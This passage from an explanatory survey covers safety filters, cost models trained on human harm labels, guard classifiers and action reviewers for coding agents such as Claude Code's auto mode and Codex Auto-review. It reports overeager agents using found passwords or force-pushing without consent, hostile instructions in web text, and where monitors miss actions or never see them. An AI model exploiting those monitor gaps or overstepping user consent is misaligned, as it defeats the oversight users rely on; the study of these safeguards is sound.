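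Even a perfect filter cannot keep the system safe if a run starts in the wrong state. If the car starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it will crash whatever the filter does. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided such starts by drawing starting states at random and redrawing any from which the filter could not find a safe plan.

They also tested removing the filter after training. In simulation, a drone flying a figure of eight scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter and 31 without it. Penalizing the policy ten times as heavily for each correction during training kept the unfiltered score at about 211, but the drone still broke its safety limits. An operator who switches off a filter because it seems to slow the system down may therefore lose performance as well as protection.

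### Policies that keep triggering the filter

Earlier work on control systems found that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action. The filter overrides it each time, and the machine jerks back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. This seems to contradict the idea that engineers can design the task policy without regard to safety.

Oh and colleagues reply that the policy only has to train with the filter in place. It then learns what happens near the wall as it learns anything else about its environment. If smooth braking earns more reward than lurching, training will favour it, even if the reward has no safety term and the policy gets no information about the filter.

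The drone experiments partly support this reply. Policies trained without the filter scored 222 when they flew without it and 200 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added it. Training with the filter raised the score under the filter to 214 and roughly halved the jerkiness of the motor commands. But that training also penalized every correction, so it doesn't test whether task reward alone is enough.

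Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a problem that remains even when the filter is present throughout training. They studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then have the same replacement and earn the same reward, an effect they call *action aliasing*. If gentle and hard acceleration are both replaced by the same braking, the reward doesn't reflect that gentle acceleration was closer to being acceptable. The optimal policy still exists, as the theorem shows, but the learner may not find it.

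In a simulated quadrotor task, one algorithm's policy triggered the filter an average of 194 times per test run. Adding a penalty proportional to the size of each correction reduced this to 46 and slightly improved the average task score. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, the same penalty increased interventions from 84 to 97 and worsened the score. The penalty also makes safety part of the reward again, and someone has to choose how heavily to weight it.

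A filter can trigger often without lowering the task score. A driver who holds the accelerator down while a perfect filter does all the braking could still be driving optimally. But safety then depends entirely on the filter, and a fault in it could cause a crash.

### A filter for language-model agents

A language-model agent rarely has exact positions and speeds; it reads a description of its situation and answers in words. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a filter called ReGuard that works on the model's internal representation of such text. They fine-tuned a small language model so that the scores it assigns to possible next words also serve as safety values. A negative value predicts a failure, and the highest-scoring answer is the recovery action. During training, the margin comes from a simulator that tracks the results of the agent's words,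 such as the distance to an obstacle or the amount left in a budget.

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An agent without the filter removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but after the third the agent could no longer succeed, because it had to keep at least two items and the cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99. It checked out at $118.98. A guardrail that looked only for over-budget purchases would have flagged the problem at checkout, two removals after success became impossible. ReGuard kept this cart within budget at $40.94.

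ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, while three small models without it each succeeded with four or five. OpenAI's GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods closely.

The driving test was larger. The agent read a text description of a car's surroundings and chose a steering command at each step. In the comparison below, each system steered throughout.

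| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap shows little about current models. The comparison with the policy trained on a language model's verdicts about each action is more informative, because ReGuard learned from what eventually happened instead.

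ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its steering. It missed 44% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to rescue the car. The theorem's perfect filter would miss none of these actions.

They then used ReGuard as a true filter, which took over from three other language models only when it predicted a failure. It gave the highest success rate with all three. A classifier in the style of Llama Guard, which blocks unsafe outputs without suggesting alternatives, produced the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an output, an option a moving car doesn't have. Pairing this classifier with a good recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the classifier had learned to recognise crashes only one step ahead, when it was often too late to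 steer away.

In a third test, the filter could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction, so the test measured how well the filter timed and phrased its advice, not whether it could find the safe action.

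### Who can define failure in language

Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes instead of words, which works well when failure can be determined from a number. For example, the shopper sets a limit of $50, and the simulator checks the cart's total against it. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable signals of harm, which many areas lack, and that each filter enforces one fixed definition of failure.

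Predicting a failure may require a model of the person who reads the answer, even when the failure is easy to name. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which proposed extending safety filters to generative AI, describes an assistant whose advice could lead to a microwave accident. The filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To determine that the change is needed, it must predict what the user will do with the original advice, and there is no formula for that as there is for braking.

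For the coding agent that deletes old branches, the natural failure set is "somebody loses work they needed", but no sensor detects this at the time of the deletion. A developer could instead forbid deleting any branch that contains unique work. Software can check this rule, but it would also protect abandoned experiments that everyone wants deleted. The user who asked for the clean-up and the colleague who owns a branch may disagree about which branches to protect, and a fixed failure set can match only one of their views.

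Insults, manipulation and misleading medical advice are even harder to filter, because there is no agreed way to measure how close an answer is to being harmful, and the same sentence may help one reader and hurt another. To train such a filter, a developer first needs people to read answers and judge how harmful they are.

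## Cost models trained on human judgements of harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Peking University, used such judgements to bring the constrained formulation into language-model training. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. Annotators who care about both usefulness and safety have to merge them into one preference. The paper gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses, which is less harmful, and the other starts to explain, which is more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked. Two annotators can agree on both points and still rank the answers in opposite orders, because they weigh helpfulness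 and harm differently.

Safe RLHF collects human judgements of helpfulness and harm separately. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model*, which scores how harmful an answer is, on the harm judgements.

### Who decided what counts as harm

The annotation method comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a companion project by largely the same group. An annotator first checks a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotator then ranks several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, for example, rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking depends on the earlier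 safety labels, because annotators see them while they rank and the rules place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

For Safe RLHF, a local annotation firm found about 200 candidates with good English and tested them against answer keys that the researchers had written. The 70 who reached 90% accuracy got the work, at an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least twice the local average. The researchers wrote one guide to the harm categories, with examples, and another on the difference between ranking for helpfulness and ranking for harmlessness, which annotators could find hard to keep apart. They rechecked at least 10% of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of what they checked.

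The annotators were applying the researchers' definition of harm, because the entrance test, the guides and the batch checks all selected for agreement with the research team. Dai and colleagues gave the risk of adding their own biases as one reason for not demanding full agreement.

To test whether separate rankings helped, the researchers had annotators give the first round's answers a single overall ranking. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the single ranking, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With the single ranking, the share of checked work that the researchers approved also fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Separate rankings did reduce the confusion, but even their agreement rates are modest, since random choices would agree 50% of the time.

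In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but only 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings. It seems to be much easier to agree on whether an answer is harmful than on which of two answers is worse. If each answer has one correct label, and annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 81.68% agreement implies that about one label in ten is wrong. This estimate leaves out mistakes that all the annotators share, because those count as agreement.

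### Teaching a model where harm begins

A reward model only has to put answers in the right order. A cost model for a constraint also needs a fixed point that separates safe from unsafe, or there is nothing to compare the average cost with. Safe RLHF puts this point at zero and trains the cost model $C$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr].$$

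Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator ranked as more harmful, and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost, and the second is small when harmful answers have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it.

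Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The ranking term is then about 0.05 and the label term 0.44. If we add 5 to both costs, the difference between them is still 3, so the ranking term stays at 0.05. But the safe answer now has a cost of 4, and the label term rises to 4.02. Rankings alone would fit equally well if both costs were shifted by any amount, so they don't determine which costs fall above or below zero.

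In the conference version of the paper, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), a cost model trained only on rankings, without the label term, distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 55.4% accuracy. This was little better than guessing, and no threshold separated the two groups. The first round's cost model, trained with both terms, reached 95.62%. It also ranked answers with 74.47% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for the rankings-only model.

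### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to require a cost of zero or less for every answer to every question. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They trained the language model with the self-adjusting multiplier already used in constrained reinforcement learning. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

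The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test questions. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, annotators labelled them, and the researchers fitted new reward and cost models before training the language model again. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the questions that succeeded. Both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs in the first round, and in 1,973 of 33,300 pairs in the third.

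On a separate set of test questions, annotators marked 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. Ratings from people who compared the two models' answers imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, but none combined helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

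These were large improvements for a small model in 2023. But the people who counted the harmful answers came from the same team that had labelled the cost models' training data. The fall to 2.45% is therefore good evidence that the language model learned this team's standard of harm, but weaker evidence that it learned anyone else's.

The constraint itself does not imply such a low rate either. A very safe answer can have a strongly negative cost, which offsets a harmful answer in the average, whereas a robot cannot have fewer than zero collisions. A model whose answers have a cost of −5 four times out of five and +5 the fifth time has an average cost of −3, which meets even the stricter limit although a fifth of its answers are harmful.

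### Meeting the limit with stated confidence

Training measures the average cost on a sample of questions, and a model that meets the limit there may exceed it on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that keeps some questions out of training. It trains the language model to keep the average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, below the limit. It then runs the model on the reserved questions and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost. The method returns the model if this bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

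If the limit is 0, a model whose average cost on the reserved questions is −0.3 can pass or fail depending on the number of questions. When individual costs have a standard deviation of 4, the 90% upper bound on the average is about −0.04 with 400 questions, so the model passes, but about +0.2 with 100 questions, so it fails.

If a designer accepts a 10% risk, the method guarantees that it will return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time. The proof relies on a standard statistical approximation and assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix can change, for instance when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

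In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so this is reasonable support for the bound. However, every trained model passed the held-out test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the limit. GPT-4 compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 questions and judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

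A more basic problem with the threshold is that HC-RLHF drops the label term from the cost model's loss and trains on rankings alone, which don't determine where zero lies. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. The guarantee that the average cost is below zero is still valid, but it no longer implies that the average answer falls on the safe side of any boundary the annotators marked.

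### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget. Their training objective is

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

When only collisions beyond the budget are penalised, the two-policy robot gains by using the reckless policy more often until it reaches the budget. Beyond that point, any penalty above 1 makes further use a loss, so the best mixture is optimal and nobody has to find an exact penalty. An ordinary fixed penalty on every collision could not make the robot prefer that mixture, whatever the size of the penalty.

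Pandit and colleagues also prove that a large enough penalty keeps any excess over the budget small. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 100 limits the excess to 0.1, because breaking the constraint can gain at most 10 points. They chose a moderate penalty by experiment and did not calculate the one the theorem requires. They state that the result limits the average cost, not the cost of each answer, although the paper's title uses the word "certifiable".

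They also changed the judge, training a classifier on 2,500 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, with no rankings, and using its output between 0 and 1 as the cost. One of their two reasons for abandoning Safe RLHF's cost model is that five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons overwhelm the labels and push the costs of some safe answers above zero. This does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels with every comparison and so has twenty label terms and ten comparison terms. Under that loss, if the model could set each cost freely, the labels would push the cost of any safe answer back below zero.

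There is better support for the other reason, that the old cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer said it was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the new classifier scored it 0.05.

Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model passed only 94 and the new classifier passed 786. Human reviewers confirmed that 714 of the 786 were safe, so the old model must have rejected at least 620 safe answers. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since reviewers found that about 9% of the answers each judge passed were unsafe. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, with harmful ones for comparison, the new classifier scored 0.91 on the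 same model's answers, the old one 0.07, and human reviewers 0.89.

The old model's poor performance is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. Different questions and different labelling standards may each explain part of the gap. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything a wrongdoer could use, whatever the user's intention.

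On 1,172 questions, people judged the answers of the language model trained with both changes less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. On 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The jailbreak result is less convincing because the cost model used to judge these answers was also used to train the language model that did better.

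### Making the trade-off when the model answers

With all these methods, changing the safety limit means retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against cost when the model answers. In the simplest version of the method, LARA, the model writes several answers to each question and the system delivers the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus the multiplier times the cost.

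Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the system picks the first. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the value the researchers calibrated for one Llama model, the first answer scores 2.6 and the second 3.6, so the system picks the second.

The key step is calibrating the multiplier on a small set of sample questions. Raising the multiplier can only lower the expected cost, so a simple search can find the smallest one that meets the limit. A theorem bounds the error in this estimate, which shrinks as the number of questions and sampled answers grows. This guarantee covers complete answers, so the calibrated multiplier is only a reasonable guess for versions that steer the model word by word.

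On 1,024 test questions, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods applied when the model answers. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains directly on the preference data without reinforcement learning, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

Those results rely on reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, changing the multiplier made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as one general quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so the researchers recommend using those models for evaluation. They may be right, but LARA's own cost model was trained on BeaverTails, which the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF also created. If only judges trained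 on that group's annotations detect a change, the score may have changed more than the harm did.

### When the cost model is wrong

HC-RLHF and LARA's calibration theorem both account for sampling error, the chance that a limited set of questions gives a misleading average. Both treat the cost model's scores as correct. Suppose one question in ten involves a kind of harm that the cost model underestimates by 10 points. The true average cost is then 1 point higher than the measured one. A larger held-out test tightens the upper bound but doesn't correct this 1-point error.

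Of these later methods, only Certifiable Safe RLHF tries to correct the cost model, and it reports measured accuracy rather than a guarantee. Its theorem, like the others, applies to the cost model's output, whether or not that output is accurate. Better labels would help with mistakes in applying the categories, but not with harms outside them. For example, none of the 14 categories explicitly includes the accidental loss of a colleague's work, so a cost model built on them may not penalize an agent that deletes the wrong branches. Safe RLHF also judged one question and one answer at a time, which leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation.

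### Graders that apply written rules

Annotators also apply preferences that nobody asked for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would have been useless to people in other countries. Correcting a preference like this, or changing the safety policy, usually means collecting labels again.

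OpenAI researchers instead write the policy as a list of short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities becomes the safety score. The researchers fit the weights on synthetic answers so that a brief, polite refusal of a dangerous request scores higher than a preachy refusal, which scores higher than compliance. People still judge answers, but far fewer of them; the researchers labelled 518 themselves to refine the language model's instructions. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

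The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. Its main advantage over the model trained on human feedback was that it refused fewer harmless requests, while the two were about equally safe.

Mu and colleagues use a separate judge for safety but add its score to the helpfulness reward. This leaves no fixed limit on harm, so a helpful enough answer can in principle make up for a broken rule. The grader also has to be capable. The smallest model they tried judged the statements with 44% accuracy and the largest with 94%. Written rules make some errors easier to find, because a reader can check the list for a missing harm, which is harder to do with the thousands of labels behind a cost model. But the people concerned still have to agree on the rules,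 and Mu and colleagues assume they already have.

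## Classifiers and reviewers around deployed models

Developers use cost models and rule-based graders during training. Once a language model is deployed, they often add another safety judge, which checks what users ask, what the model answers or what it is about to do. This judge does not change the task model and can only stop or flag individual answers and actions.

### Guard models

A *guard model* is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. At first, developers had only tools built for moderating online posts, which applied one fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's question from a chatbot's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model that Meta trained to avoid both problems.

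Llama Guard receives a list of harm categories with a description of each, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. It replies "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text violates. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

The original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Developers can supply their own list instead. To make the model follow whatever list it receives, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated and changed the example's label to "safe".

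The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word, and the developer compares it with a threshold. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) caution in *POLY-GUARD* that there is no clear evidence that such scores are accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.4 need not mean a 40% chance of harm.

A test of 19 guard models, using examples based on more than 150 published policies in eight fields, found that accuracy varied widely between fields. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the violations in cybersecurity, but only 29% in code generation and 3% under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The older Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the same GDPR violations. The guards also tended to miss violations rather than raise false alarms.

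More recent guards include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer writes, and Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed list of harms. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both to check a coding agent's commands. In one of its two benchmarks, Qwen3Guard blocked no commands, dangerous or harmless. A command such as "./tool" contains nothing resembling a threat or a slur, and its safety depends on what it does and what the user wanted.

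### What Claude Code's reviewer receives

An *action reviewer* is a separate model that allows or denies each action an agent proposes, so that a person doesn't have to. Claude Code used to ask its users about most commands and file changes, and they approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped paying attention to what they were approving. Some users switched the requests off, which also removed the protection. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which hands most of these decisions to a classifier.

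Anthropic had collected real examples of overeager agents and mistaken ones, so it tuned the classifier to catch both. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. A mistaken agent may assume a shared branch is its own. The classifier should also block harmful actions that result from hostile text in a web page or from an agent pursuing its own goals.

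Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, run commands the user has narrowly pre-approved, and edit files inside the project. The classifier receives most of the rest, including other shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends very broad pre-approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything skip review.

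The review has two stages. First, a model gives a quick one-word verdict on the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict replaces the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. An agent about to delete branches might write that the user has already agreed or that the branches certainly belong to the user. Anthropic removes such statements so that they cannot influence the verdict. The classifier doesn't receive the output of commands either. A separate check looks for hostile instructions in that output and warns the agent about them.

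Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and command output made the classifier less accurate on overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages along with the explanations and output produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies the action if the classifier returns no verdict, for instance because a request times out. The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

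### False alarms, misses and rare dangers

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

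The reasoning stage can overturn a block but never add one, so it removes false alarms but increases misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday safety, but it represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

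Suppose 100,000 actions reach the reviewer and 100 of them are dangerous. At a miss rate of 17%, the reviewer blocks 83 dangerous actions and allows 17. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous.

The fast filter alone would miss only about 7 dangerous actions, but it would block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage lets through 10 more dangerous actions and avoids about 8,100 false alarms. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the full system would catch about 8 of them and still raise about 400 false alarms. Only about one in fifty blocks would then be correct.

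A false alarm in auto mode is usually a minor problem, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. Users can also tell the agent to retry a blocked action, but after several mistaken blocks in a row, they may not check the next one carefully.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approval, and arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. To find out how well people review, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

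The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

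The study is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but the gap may be smaller in real work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions often look like reasonable problem-solving. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100% without finishing any work.

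Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The figures also depend on the judgement of the model that graded the harm.

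### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. If it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, a separate agent decides whether to allow it.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that training optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Keeping this decision separate also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

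In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted its user 720 times.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but this is weak evidence of safety, because people who approve nearly everything will approve some dangerous actions too. At a 99.1% approval rate, the reviewer would deny six or seven out of 720 such requests, so all seven denials in the illustration could have been false alarms.

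OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from hostile instructions to run code or steal data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor.

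These results don't show that Auto-review is more accurate than Anthropic's auto mode, whose classifier caught 83% of real overeager actions. That classifier also did better on synthetic cases, catching 94% of attempts to leak data. Synthetic examples may be more obvious than the mistakes agents make in practice.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect this kind of system to do so. In tests, it approved some commands that it should have denied. They also do not present it as protection against a *scheming* model, one that strategically hides its intentions. They recommend additional safeguards against scheming, including monitoring the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before acting.

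### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Accuracy figures cover only the actions that a reviewer receives. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's auto-review does not run for routine actions that the sandbox already permits. Wu and colleagues ruled out a direct comparison with Codex because most of the harms in their benchmarks would never have reached its reviewer under the default settings. A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but actions inside it can still harm the user's own project.

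Claude Code has a similar gap for edits to project files. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were such edits. Anthropic exempts them because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which stores successive versions of a project. But version control can restore only the versions saved in it, and an agent can also overwrite work that hasn't been saved there yet.

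Users can create gaps too, because a rule that pre-approves a harmless command may also cover a destructive variant they did not anticipate. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, with a short wait for each one.

### Effects that the command does not show

A reviewer may be unable to tell what a command will do, even when it can read the command. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command that follows instructions stored in the project. Those instructions delete only temporary files in one project, but delete the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer that receives only the request and the command has identical input in both cases, so if it gives the same verdict, it is wrong in one of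 them.

To measure this problem, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also built a reviewer, Caper, that runs each command in an isolated environment and examines a short report of the effects. If Caper approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tells the agent why.

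| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode test used Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it is better evidence about the design than about the product customers use. Without the report, Caper's model prevented much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the safe twins as well. Predicting the effects from the project's files prevented more harm but did not reduce false alarms, because the predictions left the model uncertain. The model could separate most of the dangerous tasks from their safe twins only when it had the observed effects.

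Caper did even better when its model received the report and the command but not the conversation. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the model blocked no safe twins. This fits Anthropic's finding that extra text can make verdicts worse. In these tasks, however, the user never wanted the hidden damage, so the reviewer doesn't need to see the request. If an agent deletes a database, the reviewer has to know whether the user asked for that.

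Testing a command by running it works only if the system can undo it. Caper disables network access during the trial, because restoring a project cannot bring back data that has already left the machine. For the remote branches, the trial would show that the command tried to contact the server, but not whose work it would delete there.

Anthropic has since given its classifier more information without running commands first. Before an action that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier receives a summary of the project's current state. Before code leaves the machine, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

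### Consent that does not cover the action

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for a project). The agent then force-pushes, replacing the history stored on the shared server, although the user never mentioned doing that. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

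Under the current rules, a general request is not consent. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. Everyday requests often fall between the two. If a user says "delete the old branches on the server", the action and the place are clear, but it is unclear whether a colleague's branch that nobody has touched for six months counts as old.

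Some rules prevent this kind of error because no consent can override them. By default, the classifier must block attempts to send private code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such rules also block some legitimate requests.

### Harm from what the agent leaves undone

Suppose the agent creates a temporary access key for the server, deletes exactly the right branches and stops. Every action was permitted, but anyone who finds the key can still use it. A reviewer that checks one action at a time has nothing to block, because the problem is that the agent didn't revoke the key.

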